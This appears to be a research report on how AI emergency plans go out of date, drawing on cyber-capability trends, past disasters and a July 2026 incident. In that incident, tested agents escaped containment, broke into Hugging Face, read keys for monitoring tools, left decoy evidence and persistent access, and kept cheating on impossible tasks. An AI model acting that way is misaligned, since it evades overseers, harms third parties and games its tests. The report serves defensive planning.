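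If a capability doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold within six months of an annual review and eightfold by the next one.

Four months is close to current estimates. AISI tracks how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Eightfold growth would raise that to about two hours.

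In November 2025, AISI estimated that this measure was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a lasting change. For software engineering, a broader skill, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found slower growth in cyber capability.

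| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
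| METR data with Mythos Preview | 4.0 months | 8 times |

These figures measure the length of tasks, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. They are also uncertain, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few experts have timed themselves on those six. However, leaving out any single model only moves the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, because without that limit the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a task length for them.

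AISI's test networks provide a more concrete example of the same trend. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported at the time that the model got stuck on the other network, Cooling Tower. A later version of the same model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so an assumption in a plan can become false even when no model with a new name has appeared.

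Models then solved Zero Energy before the end of the year. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them throughout 2026. AISI sees no evidence of a slowdown, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of the firm's own 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

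Forecasts have also changed quickly, and planners often use them to decide how long a plan will last. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, estimated that actual progress had reached only about two-thirds of the pace in that scenario. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts hardly moved in August.

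In November, Lifland's median for AI that can take over AI research fell from about 2030 to 2027. All the group's forecasters now expect such AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a METR investigation at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

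Other forecasters are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He considers a plan bad if it needs time beyond 2027, and equally bad if it works only when the crucial events happen that year. For an emergency planner, the size of the revision matters more than the new date. A plan that relied on the August forecast would have been out of date three months later, even if the November forecast also turns out to be wrong.

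People who write about AI for governments have already found that a year is too long to wait between updates. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in *Science*, called for governance that adapts as AI changes. In October 2025 the leaders of the International AI Safety Report published an update between its annual editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not capture the pace of change. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, including work less than a year old.

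### What a test network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated defences but nobody to watch them or respond. A typical run lasted 15 hours, which indicates how much time responders might have, but the test cannot show whether a security team would have noticed the models and acted in that time, as an emergency plan requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports a similar gap in the April test, where a model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

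Other conditions also favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public versions, and one of Windows' protections against password theft was off. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Because of the router fault, the models did not have to break in from outside, although they still had no passwords. AISI warned that a real attacker would first have to gain access and then avoid or outpace the defenders (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). But in a loss of control incident, the agent may already be inside the laboratory's own network, so the fault makes the test more realistic for such incidents.

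In other ways, Zero Energy may have been harder to attack than a real company, because it had no staff to make mistakes and no outdated equipment. It also lacked the cloud services that most companies use, which could make an attack easier or harder. AISI considers the results a minimum for what the models can do, since larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance might improve performance.

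Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations on their own. He expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, but said detection helps only if they react in time. Planners can therefore no longer assume that a strong network will hold by itself.

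### Objections to the argument

One objection is that much of an emergency response has little to do with what AI systems can do. Every organisation needs someone in charge, working telephones and tested backups. Emergency managers prepare the functions that most emergencies need instead of writing a separate plan for each threat, an approach they call all-hazards planning. AISI's July incident supports the objection. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers, declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done. These ordinary cybersecurity steps worked against some very capable agents. After Zero Energy, Haigh likewise said that the NCSC's advice had become more urgent but was not new.

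The objection is right that the functions in a plan will still be needed, but the numbers attached to them can change. The NCSC has long told organisations to install security updates, and it now wants those with systems exposed to the internet to do so within hours instead of days. Similarly, a laboratory will still need engineers on duty in two years, but whether two engineers and a 15-minute check are enough will depend on how many agents there are and how quickly they act.

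A related objection is that an AI system needs chips, electricity and network connections, however capable it becomes. Gruetzemacher describes work at RAND that uses such physical limits for security. Geist and Moon (2025) looked for fundamental limits on what very advanced AI could do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) then proposed security measures based on physical and informational limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around. Such a system would have to rely on methods with a significant chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people to help it. Gruetzemacher also suggests switches that let people physically shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that obeys only commands with cryptographic authorisation.

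The best argument that some containment measures will keep working as AI capabilities grow is that they rely on physical limits. A data centre without power stops computing, whichever model it runs. But a physical limit protects people only if they have built a control that uses it. If the only way to cut the power is through software that an agent can reach, the plan still depends on whether the agent is capable of blocking the shutdown.

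Planners can also infer little from physical limits about how much an AI system can do with the resources it has. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Cost is only a rough guide to computation, since companies price models differently, but the drop shows that the same work can soon take fewer resources. A plan to cut the power should therefore remain valid much longer than an alarm triggered by unusually heavy computer use.

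Sceptics also point out that capability spreads into everyday use more slowly than it grows in tests. Observer argues that even if AI progress stopped, the effects of existing systems would take more than a decade to work through institutions and labour markets. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer, and the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied.

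For much of society, this is a good reason to expect dependence on AI to grow gradually. A hospital that can work without AI today will probably still be able to next spring, so its shutdown plan may need to change less often than an AI developer's. The objection is weaker for AI developers, where new models are used first and agents already write most of the code. Naam's data also measure how reliably AI does useful work, but AI can cause an incident without being reliable. In AISI's July incident, agents took unsanctioned action in only about 8% of runs, which was enough to cause an emergency.

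Slow adoption does not keep a capability rare for long either. AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. A developer can stop the current incident by switching off a dangerous model, but within months someone else may be running an equally capable one. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

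### Which parts perish quickly and which last

The parts of a plan that depend on AI agents' abilities, speed or numbers go out of date quickly, while those that depend on people, law or physical separation last longer. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Part of the plan | What makes it fail | Likely lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits, such as 15 minutes to check an alarm | Agents act faster | Months |
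| Triggers based on a test score or capability rating | Models outgrow the scale | Months, sometimes a single new model |
| Software barriers expected to confine an agent | Models find new ways through | Months |
| People checking each agent's activity | The number of agents grows | Months at AI developers, longer elsewhere |
| Switching off one company's model to keep a capability out of use | Open-weight models catch up | About four to seven months after the model's release |
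| Working without AI during a shutdown | People come to depend on it | Already doubtful at AI developers, probably years in most other institutions |
| Named decision-makers, deputies and outside contacts | Staff leave or change jobs | Years, if someone keeps the names current |
| Offline backups and separate telephones | Someone connects them to the main network | Years |
| Physical control over power and network cables | People lose access or are unwilling to use it | Many years |

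In the invented laboratory's plan, growing capability threatens all four planning assumptions but leaves most of the authority and resources intact. At the end of 2026, the engineers would probably still have the right to disconnect the test environment, a printed telephone list and working backups. But the plan would still give them 15 minutes to look for an approved reason before using any of these, and that delay could make the rest of the plan useless. Changing the 15-minute period would take a one-line edit, but someone would have to notice that it is out of date.

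## What written plans did in earlier emergencies

Emergency plans can fail even when the hazard barely changes. Oil companies, nuclear operators and governments had plans for several of the worst disasters of recent decades, and sociologists and public inquiries have examined why those plans helped so little. Most of the reasons they found would apply to plans for AI loss of control even if AI capabilities stopped growing.

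### Plans that reassure without helping

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. The sociologist Lee Clarke went there four months later to study the response. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he recalls that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have spill plans, but Clarke told a former oil worker that they "read like fantasy documents". The phrase became the central idea of his book *Mission Improbable*, which applies it to plans that have no chance of succeeding but serve organisations and the public as symbols of control.

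The most important plan in Alaska was that of Alyeska, the oil companies' joint pipeline operator, which had to respond first. The plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of those pages were maps and equipment lists. State regulators had insisted on a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, so Alyeska added two pages about such a spill and called it highly unlikely. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* describes what the company expected and what happened. Booms are floating barriers that hold oil in place, and dispersants are chemicals that break it into fine droplets.

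| | Alyeska's scenario | The Exxon Valdez spill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200,000 barrels | 260,000 barrels |
| Booms | On site within five hours | Around the ship after at least 35 hours |
| Dispersant | No time given; 9 to 17 hours in a scenario for a smaller spill | 4,000 gallons in stock, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Weather | Light wind and low waves | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour on the third day |
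| Coordination | Flawless communication between all agencies | By one account, nobody willing to take important decisions alone |
| Result | 5% of the oil left in the environment | Oil on almost 1,100 miles of shoreline after two weeks |

Clarke is right that carrying out the strategy better would not have been enough. The dispersant in stock was less than 1% of what an effective response required, and anyone could have discovered that before the accident by comparing the two amounts. Many people in Alaska thought that the strategy was sound and that the organisations had carried it out badly. The late arrival of the booms is evidence of poor execution, since Alyeska's barge was waiting for replacement and its crew had unloaded the equipment.

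Clarke doubts that greed explains the plan, because the state's environmental agency had approved it and the Coast Guard had reduced its own ability to track ships. He thinks that after 12 years without a catastrophe, everyone had learned to disregard evidence that one was possible. The planners had also applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, to a huge spill. Guillén's (2001) review of Clarke's book describes how electricity companies similarly based plans for nuclear accidents on their experience with storms.

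AI developers borrow in a similar way when they adapt their procedures for computer break-ins, which is reasonable as long as the borrowed steps still work in the new conditions. In the invented laboratory's plan, cancelling an agent's passwords is a routine task that engineers can practise. The instruction to "search all company systems for copies of the agents" is just as short, but the engineers may never have tried it against a system that hides its copies, so that step could be a fantasy even if the rest of the plan is realistic.

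Guillén criticises Clarke for wavering over whether fantasy documents are merely useless or make disasters more likely. Guillén suspects the latter, because people who trust a plan may become less watchful. The Alaskan evidence is consistent with this but does not settle it. In the early 1980s, Alyeska gave the members of its dedicated spill team other main duties. Confidence in the plan could explain that decision, but so could years without a big spill. Clarke does not dismiss planning altogether, and his book includes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm.

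### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued that people rely too much on predicting dangers. The blog post *reason magazine resilience vs* (2007) reproduces his definitions of two strategies. In anticipation, "a central mind" predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Resilience is the "capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". Banning a risky medicine is anticipation, while an industry that can quickly develop drugs for new diseases provides resilience. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky argues that resilience is usually the better strategy, but he accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

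An emergency plan contains both triggers for specific types of incident and general resources such as spare staff, backups and money. A trigger depends on somebody having predicted the incident, while general resources are useful even in emergencies that nobody predicted. In Alaska, the improvised response did better than the planned one in at least one place. Alyeska's scenario for a small spill had booms protecting the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. After the real spill, no major organisation protected it for several days. Fishers from the town of Cordova and other villages then pooled their money, bought booms from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

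The fishers had time to order equipment from another continent because oil drifts slowly. A laboratory dealing with fast AI agents would need its spare equipment in the building. Resilience also means learning from mistakes, which people can do only if they survive them with enough control to do better next time. Wildavsky's advice therefore suits small AI incidents, from which a developer can recover, much better than it suits loss of control in the strict sense. His exception for large-scale harm covers that case, so planners there have to rely more on anticipation, despite its poor record.

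### Why the planning may matter more than the document

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American authorities wrote many plans for terrorist emergencies. In 2003 the disaster researchers Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell warned that this emphasis on the written plan drew attention away from planning, which they saw as a continuing process that includes training and exercises. Many emergency managers also think the process matters more than the document.

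In January 2005, Storm Gudrun left 340,000 homes in Sweden without power. In *Preparing for Preparedness*, Eriksson (2010) found that one municipality did not use its earlier preparedness work when it responded. A small group had done that work, and its knowledge had not reached the people who had to respond. Much of the work also did not fit the storm. The responders instead managed the emergency as they had managed a flood half a year before. They had learned from responding to the flood, which had posed some of the same problems, such as how to keep the public informed.

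Eriksson and McConnell (2011), in *Contingency planning for crisis management*, conclude more cautiously that good planning does not guarantee a good response, and poor planning does not make a bad one inevitable, because much else affects the outcome. Eriksson's summary of the paper mentions the nature of the crisis, the leaders' ability to decide under stress, and the behaviour of volunteers and other organisations. Officials may also plan for political reasons, since a plan shows the public that they are in control, and it can do this well even if it is useless in an emergency.

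The evidence that the planning process matters more than the written plan is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Eriksson and McConnell argue from theory, and Eriksson's other work rests largely on interviews in Swedish municipalities. Neither compares organisations that trained hard with similar ones that only wrote a plan. Some documents are also useful regardless of what people learned by writing them, such as a contact list that gives an engineer the head of security's telephone number at 2 a.m.

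The research better supports the narrower point that responders nearly always have to depart from the plan. Government Technology's *Emergency Planning*, an excerpt from a handbook for American local governments, favours principles over detailed procedures and recommends training people in the most likely responses while encouraging them to improvise. In practice, crisis managers are often judged differently. *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach* (Svensson, 2024) describes research into how crisis managers understand good performance. The researchers, Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic, identified 11 indicators, all of which stressed rationalisation, control, or following routines and plans. An engineer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to wait the full 15 minutes before disconnecting an agent, even when the agent is plainly moving faster than the planners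 expected.

### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. By June 2023 more than 225,000 people there had died with Covid-19. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

The government's only pandemic strategy was written for influenza in 2011, after a review of the response to swine flu, which had officially killed 457 people in Britain. It was meant to be flexible enough for other diseases, but Hallett found that it was not. It also gave too little attention to preventing a pandemic and to the social and economic damage the response might cause. Three successive health secretaries left it unchanged, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. Nobody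 had imagined the legally enforced stay-at-home order of March 2020.

Influenza was a sensible priority, and Hallett agrees that it remains the biggest predictable threat from disease. The planners' mistake was to leave out almost everything else. Coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous disease earlier in the century, and British scientists had called them a "clear and present danger". Yet the country had no test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly. Such a system could have helped against many diseases, so the planners could have built it without guessing which virus would come.

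It was also hard to tell who was responsible for what. People at the hearings called the inquiry's charts of the bodies involved in preparedness "spaghetti diagrams". Governments had held exercises for years but had not learned enough from them. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific advice and did not question it enough.

Hallett recommends that planners consider a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". She also wants them to start from what the country can do, because the same virus is less dangerous to a country that can trace infections. Similarly, an AI laboratory cannot judge how dangerous an escaped AI agent would be without knowing how quickly its staff could disconnect it.

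She accepts, however, the view of two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. False alarms also do harm, and too many of them make people ignore the next warning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a new, adaptable national strategy, with a thorough reassessment at least every three years. That schedule would have required at least two reassessments between 2011 and 2020, but three years would be far too long to wait before reassessing a plan that depends on what AI agents can do.

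### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

BP's experience in the Gulf of Mexico closely resembles Alyeska's. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP had told regulators that it could remove nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day from the sea, about eight times the highest estimate of the leak. The US government estimated that August that skimming ships had collected about 3% of the oil. Equipment that engineers improvised at the wellhead captured about 17%.

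The national commission that investigated the disaster found that BP's response plan named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier and listed walruses among the animals at risk, although none live in the Gulf. Regulators had approved the plan. More importantly, neither the industry nor the government had a proven way to stop a leak at that depth. Clarke suspected during the spill that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water. He presented this as a guess, but the commission's findings support the broader point that the industry's ability to drill had advanced faster than its ability to respond. The danger was already known, because a huge blowout in the same gulf in 1979 had lasted almost ten months.

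TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, had based the plant's protection on the false assumption that a tsunami would reach no more than about six metres. The wave of 11 March 2011 was about 14 metres high and flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but managers considered the estimate too uncertain to act on and asked for more study. The independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made, partly for this reason.

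The response then depended on things that the tsunami had destroyed. The accident manuals were written for operators who could read their instruments, but the instruments had lost power, and workers had to collect car batteries to run them. Officials evacuated the nearby emergency centre, which lacked proper protection from radiation. The prime minister's office dealt directly with the plant, which left it unclear who was in command. Because of one false assumption, the reactors' safety systems and the emergency measures failed at the same time.

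The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a wave of about 13 metres. Its builders had placed it on ground about a metre higher than that, and its reactors shut down safely. Anticipation succeeded here, which qualifies Wildavsky's general preference for resilience over anticipation. A high site also protects a plant without relying on anyone to make a good decision during the emergency.

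### What South Korea did differently

In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS, a coronavirus disease, to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals and killed 38 people. Hospitals and officials were slow to identify and trace cases. The government then changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency and health officials could trace contacts through telephone and payment records. On 17 December 2019 the country's disease control agency held a tabletop exercise about a family who returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. Participants had to work out how to test for a virus that nobody had identified.

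China reported the first cluster of Covid-19 cases two weeks later. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February 2020 and was soon testing thousands of people a day. By the end of the year, about 900 people there had died of the disease, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about a third larger.

South Korea had advantages besides preparation. Its people had recent memories of MERS and readily wore masks, and it has no open land border. The exercise came too late to build much capacity, and it matched the real event closely partly by luck. The legal changes are better evidence that preparation helped, because without them regulators could not have approved tests so fast. South Korea had used an earlier failure to identify what it could not do, and then fixed those gaps. Britain had more paperwork but had not built a comparable ability to expand testing.

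### Whether preparedness scores predicted Covid-19 outcomes

Comparing more countries could avoid the problem of picking convenient examples. In October 2019, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to handle epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea scored 70.2 and New Zealand 54.0, yet both had far fewer deaths per person than the United States or Britain in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic.

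The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, an international research group, compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* in 2022. They found no meaningful link between countries' pandemic preparedness scores and their infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Differences in the age of countries' populations explained about 47% of the variation in that share. Countries where people trusted the government and each other tended to have fewer infections.

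These comparisons are difficult because rich countries usually have higher scores, older populations and more complete records of deaths. Suppose good preparation halves the risk of dying, but an older population triples it. The prepared country would still have 50% more deaths per infection than an unprepared young one, so a simple comparison would make preparation look harmful. Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for age and unreported deaths in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023, and found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality. However, the result did not hold when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

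The dispute has not settled whether preparedness, as the index measured it, saved lives, but it does show that a high score was a poor guide to how well a government would perform. The index mostly counted laws, plans and facilities, and could not measure whether leaders would use them in time. A ranking of AI developers by their published emergency plans would have the same weakness.

### What inquiries leave out

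Governments rarely hold public inquiries into emergency responses that went well. Suppose that 90% of emergency plans contain an untested assumption. Inquiries would then find one in about 90% of failed responses, even if untested assumptions had no effect on the outcome. Pairs such as the Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa nuclear plants are more informative because the same earthquake and tsunami struck both, but such pairs are rare.

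Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right. In 2008, TEPCO's managers were weighing the calculation of a 15-metre wave against other estimates, though it looks decisive now. For this reason, Eriksson warns against judging planners too harshly in hindsight. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that "lessons learned" reports are often fantasy documents themselves, written to prove that somebody has done something. Official findings are therefore most reliable on facts that do not depend on hindsight, such as how much dispersant was in stock or whether a country could expand its testing.

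### How far the comparison with AI holds

The tsunami risk at Fukushima was much the same in 2011 as when engineers chose the site, and crude oil does not become harder to clean up each year. Covid-19 is a partial exception, since faster-spreading variants appeared within the first year. But none of these hazards gained entirely new abilities within months, as AI models do, and none could read the plan or work around it. Earlier disasters therefore provide little evidence about how quickly an AI plan goes out of date or how to respond to an opponent that adapts.

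Earlier emergencies are better evidence of flaws present when a plan is signed than of flaws that develop as the hazard changes. False assumptions, untested capacity and unclear command recur in these cases, and all three can occur even when the hazard stays the same. An AI developer can have all three problems in its first week with a new plan.

AI developers can test their plans more realistically than the other planners could. Nobody could produce a 14-metre wave to test a sea wall, and BP could not cause a deepwater blowout for practice, but a laboratory can run an actual agent on a sealed copy of its network and measure how long its staff take to notice and disconnect it. The test would reveal shortfalls as large as having 4,000 gallons of dispersant when the plan needs 500,000, though it would not reproduce an agent more capable than any the laboratory has.

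## How existing plans fared in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and both companies had security teams that could act on alarms, so the incident was a rare test of existing arrangements against real agents. People regained control within weeks, so it was not a loss of control in the strict sense, but responders still had to detect, verify and contain it, as they would a more serious event.

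### From the first warning to the last shutdown

The fullest account is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It supplies most of the dates below, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and finds cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop. |
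| 4–5 July | An internal software service fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the service offline. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the last day. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
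| 19 July | A monitoring alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face find that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version from the same family and shuts it down. |

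OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. At the time, OpenAI's own agents were still active inside its research network. The companies linked the agents to the intrusion three days later, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of them.

### How the delays compare with the agents' speed

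The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The people responding to them mostly worked more slowly.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the late-May observation to a security incident | About 40 days |
| From the 27 June alert to a security incident | 8 days |
| From renewed internet access to the 19 July alert | 11.5 days |
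| From the first command at Hugging Face to the 19 July alert | Nearly 8 days |
| From the 19 July alert to the first stopped tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| From the 19 July alert to the last known shutdown | 10 days |
| **From one Hugging Face server to broad access** | **Under 13 hours** |

Late detection caused most of the delay. If OpenAI's alert had come with the first command at Hugging Face, at 16:07 on 11 July, and the responders had still needed five and a half hours to act, they would have begun stopping the tests at about 21:40, several hours before the 13 hours were up. The agents would already have taken passwords for some of Hugging Face's cloud services, but they would probably not have gained such broad access.

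The same five and a half hours were too long on 19 July, because within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's systems, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. A plan that assumes agents cannot tamper with monitoring would have been in serious doubt by mid-afternoon.

Searching for copies of the agents, a one-line instruction in the invented laboratory's plan, can take a lot of work. In this incident, ten days passed before the last shutdown. OpenAI had the whole company working on its response, yet it missed a little-used version of the model for six days after staff had reported the model family shut down. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that agents had left behind in the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. To remove the threat, responders therefore have to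 find what the agents left behind as well as the agents themselves.

### Why the first response missed the problem

By usual cybersecurity standards, OpenAI responded well on 5 July. It took the compromised service offline the same day, kept a copy of the evidence, cancelled the agents' passwords and blocked the route they had used. The next day it told the software's maker about the flaw. But agents found another way to the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

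The responders had fixed the route that agents used but had not removed their incentive to cheat. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and outside researchers believe that many of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks kept looking for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. When testing resumed on 7 July, agents faced the same tasks with the same incentive. In emergency planning terms, OpenAI had contained the incident for two days but had not removed the threat.

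The leaders handling the July outage also lacked information that others at OpenAI had. A team had seen the message board in late May, and responders had come across it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders were not aware of the board or its significance. As a side effect, rebuilding the service then wiped the board, which made the problem look more thoroughly solved than it was.

The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse as a communication failure, because the responders had correctly identified the source of the activity. The test was supposed to make agents attack computers, so signs of an attack were easy to accept as normal, even when the agents were attacking the wrong computers. The invented laboratory's trigger has the same weakness. The engineers there act only if they find "no approved reason" for an agent's connection, and an approved hacking test could easily look like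 such a reason.

OpenAI says such behaviour does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams. This could explain the confusion, but not why nobody passed on the observation from May. OpenAI was still reviewing those practices when it published its findings. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" in an almost identical sentence.

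### How safety restrictions hindered Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, with software that uses AI to pick out real threats from many routine warnings. But the attack took place over a weekend, and the agents had gained broad access before Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

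Hugging Face's responders then had to work out what the agents had done. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety restrictions blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The restrictions could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. OpenAI had deliberately switched off comparable restrictions on the agents it was testing.

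The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take. They ran the model on their own computers, so they did not have to send the stolen passwords in the log to another company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before an incident, but says that its experience is not an argument against safety restrictions on commercial models.

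A provider could instead approve trusted responders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme of this kind after the incident. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, considers an exception process an insufficient fallback and recommends that responders have a model they have already tested. This advice is sound for incidents involving AI developers, because responders may otherwise need approval from the company whose agents are attacking them. In July, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the source of the attack.

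SANS also thinks that most response plans are based on outdated assumptions that attackers pause between phases, tire of failed attempts and leave genuine evidence. These agents did not pause or tire, and they invented some of the evidence they left. Hugging Face's responders had to separate real damage from decoys.

By the evening of 11 July, the agents had also obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Neither company reports that agents used them to follow the response. But responders discussing their next steps there would have had no good reason to think the conversation was private, so the separate telephones in the invented plan seem worth the expense.

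### What outside investigators could check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An unreleased research model ran roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

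The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI's safety restrictions obstructed the investigators too, until the company gave them access without the restrictions.

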